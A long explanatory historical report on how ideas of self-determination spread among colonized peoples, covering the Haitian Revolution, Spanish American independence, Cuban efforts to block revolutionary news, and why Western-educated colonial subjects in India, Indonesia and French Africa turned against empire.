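# How ideas of self-determination spread among colonized peoples, and whether such ideas could be stopped

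## What is self-determination, and how did the colonial empires end?

Self-determination is the claim that a people has the right to decide its own political status, including by forming its own state. Colonized peoples made that claim against the European empires from the late eighteenth century onwards, and by 1975 those empires had almost disappeared. The United Nations estimates that 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived under colonial rule in 1945. More than 80 former colonies have become independent since. The UN still lists 17 territories without full self-government, from Western Sahara to small islands in the Caribbean and the Pacific, with nearly two million inhabitants in total (Mishra, 2026, *UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain*).

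### The basic terms

An empire is a state that rules other peoples as subordinates, without giving them equal membership. Its ruling country is the metropole, and the territories it rules overseas are its colonies. Scholars use "colonialism" and "imperialism" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* traces "colony" to the Latin *colonus*, a farmer, and "imperialism" to *imperium*, command. Some writers therefore keep "colonialism" for places that Europeans settled in large numbers, such as Algeria or Australia, and "imperialism" for places they governed without settling. Others use "colonialism" for direct rule and "imperialism" for indirect control. Thomas and Thompson (2018), in *Rethinking Decolonization*, also include "informal" empires, in which a foreign power dominates a country's economy but leaves its government in place.

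Diplomats needed a sharper test because a government could escape criticism by denying that it had colonies, as Portugal and Spain did by calling their possessions "overseas provinces". The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation exists* (1960), better known as Resolution 1541, provided one. The Assembly presumed a territory to be colonial if it was geographically separate from the country administering it and differed from that country ethnically or culturally. Evidence that the administering country had arbitrarily put the territory in a subordinate position strengthened the presumption. In its next resolution, the Assembly applied the test to Angola, Mozambique and seven other Portuguese territories. But a people whose conquerors had come over a land border could not easily invoke the test.

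"Nation" is harder to define. The philosopher David Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* (2025), treats nationalism as the beliefs that nations are real and valuable, that their members owe one another special duties, and that nations have a claim to govern themselves. To explain what makes a group a nation, he starts from the French historian Ernest Renan, who in 1882 named shared memories and a present will to live together. About twenty years earlier, John Stuart Mill had listed more factors, including descent, language, religion and geography, and gave most weight to a common political history, including a history of common humiliation. He thought none of these was either necessary or sufficient. Mill's view fits the colonies fairly well, since few of them had a single language or religion, but everyone in a colony had lived under the same foreign government.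 Anticolonial nationalist movements, meaning those that claimed self-rule for a colonized population as a nation, often had to build the nation they claimed to represent.

Peoples claimed the right to govern themselves before the phrase "self-determination" existed. Knudsen's *Moments of Self-determination* credits Lenin with developing the concept between 1903 and 1917 and Woodrow Wilson with bringing the exact words into international politics in 1918. The meaning of "self" has changed since then. Cats-Baril's *Self-determination* (2018) explains that politicians after the First World War took it to mean the nation, and that the drafters of the UN Charter in 1945 wrote "peoples" instead. In 1966 the two international covenants on human rights made self-determination a right of all peoples, but no one has properly defined "a people" in international law. For colonies, the lack of a definition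 mattered less than one might expect, because governments generally applied the rule that a new state keeps the boundaries of the colony it replaces. In most cases, therefore, the "self" was the population living within borders that a European government had drawn.

Self-determination can mean self-government within a larger state or full independence. A self-governing people runs its own internal affairs while the larger state controls such things as foreign policy. An independent people has no higher authority above its own government. After revolts in Canada in 1837, as Klose recounts in *Decolonization and Revolution*, the British politician Lord Durham proposed that an elected parliament and cabinet manage Canadian domestic affairs, with London keeping control of external and constitutional matters. Canada became a self-governing "dominion" in 1867, but Britain confirmed its full sovereignty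 only in 1931. Lawyers draw a similar line between internal self-determination, which a people exercises inside an existing state, and external self-determination, which concerns its place among states. The Indonesian province of Aceh is a recent example of the internal kind. An armed independence movement began there in the 1970s, and in 2005 the government promised the region special autonomy in exchange for disarmament.

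The UN General Assembly accepted three ways for a colony to reach full self-government. It could become a sovereign state, enter "free association" with another state by a voluntary choice that its people remained free to revise later, or join another state on terms of complete equality between the two populations. The last option had real support. Thomas and Thompson note that many people who rejected colonialism, especially in French-speaking Africa, at first asked for political inclusion, social entitlements and respect within the empire rather than to leave it. Miller cautions that a formally sovereign state may still lack self-determination if it depends on a powerful neighbour for its subsistence.

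### How the empires ended

Decolonization is the usual name for the replacement of colonial rule by independent states. Jansen and Osterhammel, in *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, define it in two parts. The first is the break-up of several intercontinental empires and the creation of nation-states across the global South, between roughly 1945 and 1975. The second is a loss of legitimacy, as most people stopped accepting racial hierarchy as a principle for ordering the world, or political rule that a population experiences as subjection to foreign occupiers.

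The second part sets the twentieth century apart from earlier imperial collapses, when another empire usually took over the territory. When Spain lost the Philippines in 1898, the United States took the islands and fought a long war against the Filipino nationalists who had been fighting Spain. After 1945, people generally stopped expecting a new imperial ruler to follow the old one. Jansen and Osterhammel call the change "in all likelihood, irreversible". That is a forecast, though a well-informed one, and they also observe that strong states still treat weak ones in imperial ways but have more trouble justifying it.

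The first wave of independence came in the Americas between 1776 and 1826. Thirteen British colonies declared independence in 1776 and won British recognition in 1783. In the French sugar colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people revolted in 1791, fought off French, Spanish and British armies, and founded Haiti in 1804. Brazil separated from Portugal in 1822, largely peacefully. Spain's mainland colonies broke away in wars that followed Napoleon's occupation of Spain in 1808 and ended by 1826. Klose points out that the settlers of both North and Spanish America first asked for fair treatment as subjects of their kings, and turned to separation only as the conflicts hardened. Except in Haiti, power passed to people of European descent. Indigenous peoples had little share in it, and the new states often kept taking their land.

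Britain learned from its American defeat and gradually let its remaining settler colonies govern themselves. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa moved from internal self-government to sovereignty between 1839 and 1931. Here too the beneficiaries were white, and South Africa's black majority had no part in the state the settlers acquired.

Defeat in the First World War ended the land empires of central Europe and the Middle East. The Habsburg monarchy disappeared in 1918, and the Ottoman Empire shrank to what became Turkey. New states, among them Yugoslavia and Estonia, based their claim to statehood on the idea that each nation should have a state. The victors did not extend that idea to the colonies. Under the League of Nations, founded in 1919, the victors became guardians of Germany's overseas possessions and the Ottomans' Arab provinces, with a duty to guide these territories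 towards independence at some later date. In practice, Klose writes, Britain and France added their shares to their empires, and European colonial rule reached its greatest extent between the wars.

Asian colonies were the next to gain independence. Japan overran almost every European colony in Southeast Asia between December 1941 and April 1942, doing lasting damage to European prestige. On 2 September 1945, weeks after Japan's surrender, the communist leader Ho Chi Minh proclaimed the independence of Vietnam, quoting the American declaration of 1776. France fought until 1954 to keep Indochina. The Netherlands tried to retake Indonesia by force and gave up at the end of 1949. Britain left India in August 1947 and divided it into India and Pakistan. Klose estimates that between 200,000 and one million people died in the partition and more than ten million were displaced; Jansen and Osterhammel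 give about 15 million refugees and expellees. Burma and Ceylon became independent in 1948.

In 1945 the only formally independent states in Africa, apart from white-ruled South Africa, were Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia. By 1960 there were 27. Ghana became independent in 1957 after a mostly peaceful transfer of power, and 17 African colonies became independent in 1960 alone. The end of colonial rule was far bloodier where Europeans had settled. Settlers in Algeria and Kenya insisted on keeping minority rule and called for troops from France and Britain, and in both places the colonial forces interned people on a large scale and used torture systematically. The Algerian war lasted from 1954 to 1962. Portugal, then a dictatorship, fought nationalist movements in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique from 1961 until a revolution in Lisbon in April 1974, and lost its African empire the following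 year. A settler government ran Rhodesia until 1979, and South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994.

Jansen and Osterhammel cite a count of 163 colonies in 1913, 68 in 1965 and 33 in 1995. As the number of colonies fell, the United Nations grew from 51 member states in 1945 to 144 in 1975.

Scholars disagree about whether the Soviet Union belongs in this series. Klose counts its collapse, between 1985 and 1991, as a fourth phase of decolonization. Moscow had brought some of the republics into the union by force. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and by the end of 1991 the union had split into fifteen states. Jansen and Osterhammel accept that many citizens of the new states felt they had freed themselves from Russian domination, but they think the case fits badly because the republics had no worldwide movement behind them, racism played almost no part, and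 local people already held most positions of power through the Communist Party. These differences make the Soviet case a weak guide to how colonized peoples overseas came to demand self-rule, but it does show that a multi-ethnic empire could break up along national lines long after the overseas empires had gone.

### From idea to independence

Historians disagree about how much ideas explain the end of the colonial empires, compared with war, money and force. To show where an idea might have mattered, this report divides the path from an idea to an independent state into four steps, which are its own categories: formation, transmission, coordination and recognition.

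India went through all four steps. In formation, someone conceives the claim, and Indian politicians worked it out over the decades after the Indian National Congress was founded in 1885. In transmission, others hear the claim, and Indians were encouraged by news of Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 and of Wilson's speeches in 1918. In coordination, people learn that many others share the claim and organise around it, as Indians did between the wars in Mohandas Gandhi's mass campaigns. In recognition, outsiders accept the claim, as the British Parliament did in 1947 when it passed the Indian Independence Act.

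Recognition in this sense means more than membership in an international organization. India was a founding member of the League of Nations while Britain still ruled it, which in effect gave the British government a second vote.

Real cases do not always fit this scheme. No liberation movement inside Japan's colonies was ever strong enough to challenge Japanese rule, which ended in Korea because the United States defeated Japan. A people may therefore skip a step when its ruler loses a war. In Madagascar, the first three steps had clearly been at least partly completed by 1947, when a major uprising broke out. French troops crushed it, but the island still became independent in 1960, so a ruler who blocks one step may only delay the outcome.

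Colonized peoples regained control of their own affairs, in some cases after centuries, and their rulers did not expect it. After 1945, some colonial experts accepted that European rule in Asia was ending, but almost all of them, according to Jansen and Osterhammel, believed that it would last in Africa. Some writers now ask whether rulers with advanced artificial intelligence could prevent such a recovery by controlling the information through which people form a claim to self-rule, hear of it and find out who else believes it.

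## How did revolutionary ideas travel between Haiti, Spanish America and the rest of the Atlantic?

Between 1789 and the 1820s, news of revolution crossed the Atlantic by ship, often with people no government wanted to let travel. Slaveholding governments worried most about Saint-Domingue, the future Haiti, where a slave revolt began on the northern plain on the night of 22 August 1791. Two years later Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, the French commissioner in the north, proclaimed the slaves there free, and in February 1794 the revolutionary legislature in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French colonies. Toussaint Louverture, a black general who had been fighting for Spain, joined the French and became the colony's leading commander. Napoleon sent an army to retake control in 1802, and its defeat led to Haiti's independence. People elsewhere could learn from these events that slaves could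 defeat a European army, and that a European government might free them if it needed their help.

### Who carried the news

In *The Common Wind*, the historian Julius Scott (2018) uses customs figures, officials' letters and newspaper notices for runaway slaves to trace how news travelled. The shipping routes that carried it were older than the revolution. In 1788 more than a thousand foreign vessels, most of them small, called at Saint-Domingue's ports, and smugglers linked the colony with Cuba and Jamaica. Black sailors, enslaved and free, worked on many of these boats, and some spoke two or three languages.

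Runaway slaves also travelled by sea. For about a century, Spain gave asylum to fugitives from Protestant colonies who asked to be taught the Catholic faith. Enslaved Jamaicans crossed to Cuba in canoes to claim asylum. They knew of the policy because slaves who worked on trading vessels had spread word of it. Army deserters and escaped convicts joined some of the runaways near Bayamo, in eastern Cuba, where they traded illegally from unguarded harbours.

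The revolution also sent refugees abroad. Ten thousand people left Cap Français, Saint-Domingue's largest port, on a single morning in June 1793. Viddal reports in *Haitian Culture in Cuba* that eastern Cuba alone took in tens of thousands of refugees between 1791 and 1804, including planters, their household slaves and free people of colour (those of African or mixed descent). Planters who fled with their slaves therefore brought witnesses to the revolt into another slave society.

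Print reached people who could not read. On the British island of Dominica, an editor of an English-language paper complained that slaves pooled a quarter dollar on Sundays to buy *L'Ami de la Liberté*, a French newspaper from Guadeloupe, and had someone read it to them. Benedict Anderson's theory that print let strangers imagine themselves as a nation needs to include people who heard print read aloud.

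News also spread where editors printed almost nothing. Kingston's *Royal Gazette* mentioned the rising in Saint-Domingue only once in 1791, briefly, three months after it began. Yet by mid-September enslaved Jamaicans were singing new verses about it to traditional songs. In Montego Bay, a young servant named Guy heard from slaves farther east that the rebels had taken the country. Under questioning, he admitted that he and a friend carried news to estates farther west.

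Revolutionary ideas changed as people passed them on. In January 1791, slaves returning from Dominica's capital told others that the governor had granted them three days a week to work for themselves. Many stopped work, and an armed revolt followed. In Jamaica later that year, slaves heard that the king of England wanted them freed and that only the planters were preventing it. On Curaçao in 1795, slaves expected a treaty between France and the Netherlands to extend the French abolition to them, and when nothing happened they blamed the island's Dutch authorities. All three groups believed that someone in authority had already granted them something that their masters were withholding. They were demanding emancipation or better terms of work, not the right to form a state.

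The rebels at Coro, on the Venezuelan coast, went further in May 1795. One of their leaders, José Caridad González, was a runaway from Curaçao who spoke several languages and had been to Caracas several times. He promised a republic under "the law of the French", without slavery or ethnic ranks. He also campaigned against a new sales tax, tying a foreign model to a grievance his listeners already had.

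Officials and slaveholders wrote most of this evidence, and they had reason to blame strangers and foreign newspapers rather than their own treatment of slaves. Some historians think the Dominica rising owed very little to the nearby French islands. Scott disagrees, and points to the constant movement of people and newspapers between Dominica and those islands. He makes a strong case that news travelled far and fast, but it is harder to tell from his sources whether the news caused a particular revolt.

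### The quarantine of Cuba

Spain began trying to keep revolutionary ideas out of its colonies more than a year before the great slave rising of 1791 in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. In May 1790 the crown ended its asylum for foreign runaways and told officials not to admit slaves bought in French colonies or escaped from them, or any other person of colour who might bring in seditious "maxims". The following year ministers ordered searches of incoming cargoes for coins, jewellery and tobacco boxes with revolutionary inscriptions. Cuba's governors at various times refused French settlers, admitted them without their slaves, and expelled some who had already settled.

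Cuban planters' demand for slaves made it very hard to keep out news of the Haitian Revolution. *An Excess of Communication* (Ferrer, 2014) describes how the planters rushed to fill the gap the revolution had left and worked to expand slavery on the island. They needed ships full of captives, and the crews brought news. Scott finds that by 1793 North American slave traders had become Cuba's main suppliers of both slaves and information from Saint-Domingue.

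War led Spain to bring into its own colonies the people whose ideas it most wanted to keep out. After invading Saint-Domingue with the help of black rebel generals, it sent prisoners to Cuba and Venezuela. In May 1794 officials shipped 110 people from the captured port of Fort Dauphin to Havana after arresting them for republican speech and activity. Venezuela had received more than 900 prisoners the year before, and its officials locked the black prisoners in the basement of a winery in the port of La Guaira. That autumn two slaves at a bakery in the town were saying that within a year they would be as free as the blacks of Saint-Domingue.

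In February 1794, before word of France's abolition decree had crossed the Atlantic, Governor Luis de las Casas reported from Havana that slaves were spreading a rumour that the French would free them all. Ferrer argues in *Freedom's Mirror* that Cuba's planters and officials responded to the Haitian Revolution by strengthening slavery and colonial rule. Cuba's rulers had failed to stop revolutionary ideas from spreading, but they held the island by force, with the support of planters who were growing rich and feared a second Haiti. Slavery lasted there until 1886 and Spanish rule until 1898.

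A conspiracy in Cuba in 1812 shows both the failure and the success of attempts to stop revolutionary ideas. José Antonio Aponte was a free black carpenter in Havana who had served in the colony's black militia. In March of that year rebels attacked sugar estates outside the city, and the authorities soon arrested Aponte as the leader. In his house they found a book of pictures he had made of black kings, black soldiers, and scenes from the Bible and Cuban history. They questioned him about it page by page. The book has since disappeared, but historians know its contents from his answers.

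The investigators also learned that Aponte had shown his associates portraits of Haitian leaders, including Toussaint Louverture and Henri Christophe, who had crowned himself king in northern Haiti the year before. Another conspirator, Juan Barbier, posed as Jean-François, one of the rebel generals who had fought for Spain. Some of the rebels expected Haitian help. Many believed that the government in Spain had abolished slavery and that their masters were hiding the decree. The rumour had some basis, since the Spanish parliament had debated abolition in 1811. After two decades of restrictions, these men still knew the names and faces of Haitian leaders and had a garbled but recognisable account of politics in Spain.

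The authorities hanged Aponte and several others in April 1812 and put his head on public display. Risings had also broken out in other Cuban towns that year, and it is still uncertain whether he helped direct them. The government had been unable to stop black Cubans from talking about Haiti, but it could still find and kill people once they organised.

### Ideas that came from Africa

Aponte's drawings of kings fit badly with the assumption that black rebels were following the French Revolution. The historian John Thornton argues more broadly against that assumption in a 1993 article, *I Am the Subject of the King of Congo*. The title comes from the reply that Macaya, a rebel leader in Saint-Domingue, gave when French republicans tried to win him over in 1793. He said he also served the kings of France and Spain.

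Thornton argues from the fact that most slaves in Saint-Domingue in 1791 had been born in Africa. A large share came from Kongo, a kingdom in west central Africa then in the midst of long civil wars, and many of these were former soldiers whom their enemies had captured and sold. They would have known a Kongolese dispute over whether a king held absolute power by conquest or had to rule justly and with consent. A rebel from Kongo could therefore fight under a royal flag and still hold firm views about the limits of power. In Thornton's account, Europeans who dismissed royalism among the rebels as backward had missed a political tradition that did not derive from French ideas.

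The evidence for what individual rebels thought is weak because few of them left any writing. Thornton has to infer much of what they thought from Kongo's history. The rebels also had practical reasons to speak as royalists, since Spain's king was supplying them with arms. And French policy swayed some of them. A Spanish official wrote in 1795 that abolition had changed the minds of many black fighters who had sided with Spain. It seems likely that slaves in Saint-Domingue needed no French text to want freedom or to judge a ruler, but that they learned from news from France when their masters were divided and which government might make a useful ally.

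### Spanish America before and after 1808

Antonio Nariño, a wealthy merchant and official in Bogotá, is an example of an idea arriving almost entirely through print. Around the end of 1793, he translated the French Declaration of the Rights of Man from a book that came from the viceroy's household and printed about a hundred copies on his own press. He then became afraid and burned nearly all of them. The authorities arrested him in 1794 and sentenced him to ten years in an African prison, but he escaped when his ship reached Spain. No uprising followed, but because hardly anyone read the pamphlet, this is weak evidence of how persuasive the text was. The sentence does show how dangerous officials thought it might be.

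Napoleon gave Spanish Americans an opening in 1808, when he forced the Spanish king and his heir to give up the crown and put his own brother Joseph on the throne. Few people in Spanish America accepted Joseph. Creoles, people of Spanish descent born in the Americas, cited an old principle of Spanish law that authority returned to the people when the legitimate king was absent. This argument was enough to support their early demand for autonomy under the king. In April 1810 they set up a governing council in Caracas in the name of Ferdinand VII, the captive heir, and they declared independence only in July 1811.

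French and American ideas became more useful as people grew less willing to compromise. Venezuela's congress adopted a declaration of rights in 1811, and Nariño became head of an independent government in Bogotá that year. Neither would probably have happened if the Spanish monarchy had not collapsed.

*Haiti* (1987), an article in the Argentine history magazine Todo es Historia, argues that the Haitian Revolution deeply affected the men who made Latin American independence, and that creoles who had grown rich on slavery were the first to be alarmed by it. A successful revolt in one colony could therefore strengthen another colony's ties to its metropole, if the local elite feared its own slaves more than it resented distant rule.

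Haiti also gave direct help. The Venezuelan leader Simón Bolívar arrived there at the end of 1815, after Spanish forces defeated his side. Alexandre Pétion, president of the republic in southern Haiti, supplied him with several thousand muskets, powder and a printing press. In return, he asked Bolívar to free the slaves in the lands he liberated. In June 1816, Bolívar decreed freedom for slaves who would fight. The expedition failed, and Pétion helped him sail again that December.

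Pétion got only part of what he asked for. In 1821 the congress of the new republic of Colombia, which then included Venezuela, freed children born from then on to enslaved mothers, but made them work for their mothers' owners until they turned eighteen. Slavery in Venezuela lasted until 1854. Haitian muskets had helped Bolívar return to the war, but the slaveholders on his side were powerful enough to postpone the emancipation Pétion wanted. Haiti also received no invitation to the congress of American states that Bolívar called in Panama in 1826.

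### A test with returning soldiers

Historians can more easily show that people heard of a revolution than that they acted differently because of it. A chance shortage of ships in 1780 allows a rare comparison between French soldiers who went to fight in the American Revolution and others who were left behind. The French general Rochambeau had 7,683 men ready at the port of Brest to help the American rebels against Britain, but ships for only 5,028. Two whole infantry regiments, Neustrie and Anhalt, stayed behind with parts of other units, and a British blockade later kept them from joining him. The men who sailed had not volunteered for the American cause and learned where they were going only after seven weeks at sea.

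In *Revolutionary Contagion*, Jha and Wilkinson (2016) compared the French districts where the two groups of soldiers had been born. The king had asked each district for a list of grievances in 1789, and Jha and Wilkinson used a historian's earlier work to identify the most strongly democratic lists. In districts with 10 per cent more of Rochambeau's veterans, commoners were 0.58 percentage points more likely to have submitted one of these lists, an increase of about 6 per cent on the average chance of 9.45 per cent. Having more soldiers from the regiments left at Brest made no difference to the grievances. Local interest in Enlightenment writing, measured by such things as subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* and sales of banned books, had little reliable effect on its own.

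However, districts with more of the men left at Brest also had more riots and revolts in 1789, and the increase was about as large as in districts with more of Rochambeau's veterans. Jha and Wilkinson conclude that army service taught men to organise, and that service in America also gave them democratic aims.

Ottinger and Rosenberger (2023), in *The American Contribution to the French Revolution*, studied the same accident but added soldiers who came from the Caribbean with Admiral de Grasse and fought beside Rochambeau's men at Yorktown in Virginia. De Grasse's men spent only two months in America and saw little of its society, whereas Rochambeau's had lived among civilians in New England. Only the home regions of Rochambeau's men showed more support for the revolution, which Ottinger and Rosenberger take as evidence that the veterans had learned from American institutions rather than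 from combat. Unlike Jha and Wilkinson, they find no extra revolts in the home regions of the men left at Brest. The two studies count different kinds of unrest over areas of different sizes, so the finding about organising skills is less secure than the one about democratic demands.

Both studies concern free men returning to a European country, and colonial subjects may have responded differently. At least 600 black and mixed-race troops from Saint-Domingue had a similar experience, fighting on the American side at Savannah in 1779. Scott lists Henri Christophe among them. Without a comparison group like the regiments at Brest, we can't tell whether fighting at Savannah changed what these men later did.

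Rochambeau's troops left America in late 1782, but Ottinger and Rosenberger find no link between the veterans' home regions and revolt until 1789, when the French crown's authority was breaking down. The veterans' experience in America produced no measurable unrest for more than six years. Even more time passed between Nariño's printing of the Declaration of the Rights of Man in Bogotá and the fall of the Spanish king.

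## Why did Western-educated subjects turn against colonial rule?

In the 1790s Spanish officials punished Antonio Nariño for printing the French Declaration of the Rights of Man. A century later, several European governments were paying for schools in which their colonial subjects could read much the same ideas. They did so largely to save money, because colonies needed clerks, interpreters, teachers and lawyers who could work in the ruler's language, and Europeans were expensive to employ overseas. Many leaders of anticolonial movements attended these schools. A common explanation for their opposition is that governments trained people for responsible positions and then kept the best positions for Europeans.

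### Graduates without posts

*Minute by the Hon'ble T. B. Macaulay, dated the 2nd February 1835* is the best-known argument for English schooling in India. Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British historian and politician, then sat on the council that governed India. Parliament had set aside 100,000 rupees for Indian learning in 1813, and the committee in charge could not agree whether to spend it on English or on Arabic and Sanskrit. Macaulay knew neither Arabic nor Sanskrit, but he insisted that one shelf of a good European library was worth all the literature of India and Arabia. He also argued that the government was paying 77 students of Arabic a total of more than 500 rupees a month to attend college, while students of English were willing to pay fees. The governor-general adopted his policy the following month.

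Macaulay thought Britain could not afford to educate the whole population. He instead proposed educating "a class who may be interpreters between us and the millions whom we govern", in a passage reprinted in Macmillan's *Rammohun Roy and Thomas Babington Macauley on Education for Indians*. Its members would be Indian by descent but English in their tastes and opinions, and they would pass Western knowledge on to everyone else in Indian languages.

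The Minute also describes educated Indians who could not find suitable work, a problem that English schooling later created. Former students of the government's Sanskrit College had petitioned the committee for minor government posts because they could not make a living, despite ten or twelve years of study and certificates of proficiency. Macaulay took this as proof that Sanskrit was useless. He warned that the government was paying to train its own opponents, and expected any resistance to English schooling to come from these colleges. He did not consider what graduates of English schools would do if they could not find suitable work either. But he had told Parliament in 1833 that Indians with a European education might one day demand European institutions, and that this would be a proud day for England.

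Officially, these graduates could hold the highest posts. An act of 1833 declared that no Indian should be barred from office because of religion, birthplace, descent or colour, and Queen Victoria repeated the promise in 1858. The senior posts belonged to the Indian Civil Service, a corps of about a thousand men who ran the districts and staffed the upper levels of government. From 1855 it recruited by open examination, but only in London. An Indian candidate had to pay for a long sea voyage, which many Hindus believed would make them lose their caste, and then compete in Latin and Greek with boys from English schools. Satyendranath Tagore became the first Indian to pass in 1863, and few followed him. In the late 1870s the government lowered the maximum age from 21 to 19, giving Indians even less time to prepare. Lord Lytton, the viceroy, admitted in a confidential note of 1878 that the government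 had chosen to cheat Indians who claimed these posts rather than forbid their claims.

Surendranath Banerjea is the clearest case of a blocked career leading to politics. He passed the examination in 1869, fought off an attempt to disqualify him over his age, and lost his post in 1874 over an error in his paperwork. In 1876 he helped found the Indian Association in Calcutta, and the next year he toured northern India to gather support for a petition against the new age limit. He later wrote that the campaign's deeper purpose was to awaken a sense of unity among Indians. The examination gave lawyers and teachers in distant cities a shared grievance, even though very few people would ever sit it.

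The Indian National Congress first met in Bombay in December 1885, with 72 delegates, many of them lawyers and journalists. Allan Octavian Hume, a retired British civil servant, had done much of the organising. The delegates professed loyalty to the Crown. They asked for civil service examinations to be held simultaneously in India and England, for the maximum age of candidates to be at least 23, and for more elected members on the legislative councils. The Congress did not make complete independence its goal until December 1929.

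Personal disappointment does not explain the Congress very well. Its first president, W. C. Bonnerjee, was one of the most successful barristers in Calcutta, and most Indian graduates who took junior government posts never joined a political movement. The examination rules probably mattered more as an insult to educated Indians as a class, including those who had done well, since everyone could compare the rules with the promises of 1833 and 1858.

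Indonesian students provide a second case. From 1901 the Dutch government expanded Dutch-language schooling in the East Indies, but the colony had no university-level college until 1920, so ambitious students went to the Netherlands. At home the law classed them as "natives", below Europeans, and they could expect less pay and slower promotion than Europeans with similar training. Students in the Netherlands had founded a mostly social club in 1908. By 1925 it was called Perhimpoenan Indonesia (Indonesian Association) and was demanding independence. Mohammad Hatta, an economics student from Sumatra, became its chairman in 1926. A Dutch court acquitted him of sedition in 1928, and in August 1945 he and Sukarno proclaimed Indonesia's independence.

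Indonesians who studied in the Netherlands saw that the Dutch did not treat one another the way they treated Indonesians, and they gained access to other anticolonial movements. But Sukarno earned his engineering degree in Bandung, on Java, and became a nationalist without ever studying in Europe.

### Why a colony came to seem like a nation

In *Imagined Communities* (1983), Benedict Anderson tried to explain why so many graduates with grievances organised on behalf of the whole colony rather than their province, religion or language group. He compared an official's career to a religious pilgrimage. Pilgrims from distant places meet at a shrine and realise that they share a faith. Officials posted from town to town also meet strangers on the same route, and realise that they share the territory in which they are allowed to serve.

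Anderson first applied the idea to Spanish America. Creoles could rise in the administration of the colony where they were born, but they rarely received posts in Spain or in another colony. He counted only four creoles among the 170 viceroys who served before 1813. Most creole officials therefore spent their careers in one territory and could rise no further than its capital. An Indian magistrate under British rule faced a similar limit. His education might be as English as any colleague's, but he could not expect to serve in London, or even in another British colony such as the Gold Coast.

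In the twentieth century, schools brought people together in the same way and at a younger age. Boys from Sumatra, Java and Ambon read the same textbooks and met at the few advanced schools in Batavia and Bandung. They spoke different languages at home and had little shared history before the Dutch arrived, but all were "natives" of the Dutch East Indies. Anderson contrasted them with students in French Indochina, where Cambodians increasingly had their own schools and Vietnamese held many administrative posts in Cambodia and Laos. No lasting Indochinese nationalism developed, and the colony became three states.

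Anderson's theory explains the borders that nationalists had in mind better than it explains their wish to leave the empire. People who had come to see their colony as a unit could still want it to have equal standing within a larger state, as many leaders in the French empire did.

### Equality before independence

*Citizenship between Empire and Nation* (Cooper, 2014) argues that after 1945 most political leaders in French West Africa opposed colonialism but did not want each of its eight territories to become a separate state. The territories had between half a million and four million inhabitants each, and the leaders thought such small states would be poor and dependent. They preferred a federation of African territories with one another and with France. Mamadou Dia, later Senegal's first prime minister, wrote in 1955 that the nation-state was an imperialist idea and should give way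 to a multinational state.

In 1945 most Africans under French rule were French subjects but not citizens. They had no political rights, local administrators could punish them under a separate system of justice, and officials routinely used forced labour. To become a citizen, a subject had to give up Islamic or customary law in family matters and persuade officials that he lived like a Frenchman. The original inhabitants of four towns in Senegal were an exception. They had been able to vote since 1848 while keeping Islamic family law, and the French parliament confirmed their citizenship in 1916. African politicians could therefore point to people who were already citizens without being culturally French.

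The constitution of 1946 extended citizenship to the rest of French Africa, at least in principle, and Africans used it to make practical claims. In Cooper's example, a postal worker in Bamako could ask for the same sick leave as one in Toulouse. Full political equality would have been a larger concession, because it could have left European France outvoted. Charles de Gaulle spoke in 1946 of 110 million people living under the French flag, and fewer than half of them lived in European France. Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister, warned that year that France might become the colony of its former colonies.

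Scholars often treat early campaigns for equal rights as an immature form of nationalism, but the political scientist Adria Lawrence, in *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, treats them as an alternative to it. In late 1945 leaders in Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Réunion were asking for their colonies to become ordinary French departments. Senegalese leaders wanted the rights of citizens, Moroccan nationalists were demanding independence, and Algerian leaders disagreed among themselves. Lawrence argues that leaders took up independence where France refused them equality, and that crowds came out to demand independence only when a foreign occupation or a French decision to hand over power had weakened French control.

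Algeria illustrates the first part of her argument. In 1936 the French government proposed to make about 20,000 Muslims full citizens without requiring them to give up Islamic family law. The bill covered mainly graduates, officials and former soldiers, who had the best claim to equality by France's own standards. The pharmacist Ferhat Abbas, a leading supporter, wrote that year that he had looked for an Algerian nation in history and had not found one. European settlers fought the bill, and parliament never voted on it. By 1943 Abbas was asking for an Algerian state, and in 1958 he became head of the rebels' provisional government.

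Lawrence also compared France's 35 overseas territories. *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18* (McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015) presents her results with two reviewers' objections and her reply. Where France granted political rights, as in Martinique, Réunion and parts of Senegal, few people called for independence. Nationalist outbreaks occurred in nine of the eleven colonies that foreign forces occupied during the Second World War, but in none of the 21 that stayed under French control. She found no clear link between urbanisation and nationalist protest, which counts against the view that economic modernisation produced it.

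However, the occupied colonies already differed from the others before the war. Vietnamese nationalists had staged an armed revolt at Yen Bai in 1930, so the Japanese occupation cannot have created their movement. Lawrence's evidence from Morocco avoids part of this problem because it follows one territory over time. She used French archives to compile a monthly record of nationalist incidents between 1934 and 1956. Incidents were more likely when French authority was disrupted, and those incidents were more often large demonstrations. In calmer periods, activists used religious and secular holidays as cover for smaller protests.

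The two reviewers doubted that France's refusal to grant equality explained as much as Lawrence claimed. Paul MacDonald pointed out that most of the places where equality had succeeded were small and had a long history of French rule. Harris Mylonas suggested that France might have granted rights where it thought people could most easily become French, and that such people would have been less likely to want independence anyway. Lawrence replied that France had not based its decisions on where it expected nationalist resistance. She also pointed to Senegal, where France gave political rights to part of the population and at times took them away, which makes it possible to trace the effects among similar people. Senegal is better evidence against Mylonas's objection than the comparison of territories, but it covers only a few coastal towns.

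MacDonald also observed that Africans met each French concession after 1946 with further demands, and inferred that only full citizenship would have satisfied them. In Lawrence's reading, they kept asking for equality within France as long as they were making progress towards it. She does not claim that equality would have prevented independence. In 1956 France changed course and gave more power to elected assemblies in the separate African territories. Political careers then depended on each territory's capital city, and talk of independence increased. This fits Anderson's view that institutions shape the community people claim to represent, although the separate territories prevailed over the wider federation that most West African leaders had wanted.

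Britain never made Indians a promise of equal citizenship like France's, but the Congress also began by asking for admission to the existing system. MacDonald raised India as a problem for the second part of Lawrence's argument, because mass protest followed the war there even though Britain had kept control. Lawrence replied that Indians had mobilised long before the war, and that an existing movement can continue without a new disruption. Her theory therefore does not explain how the Indian movement first became a mass movement.

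### Does schooling make people less deferential?

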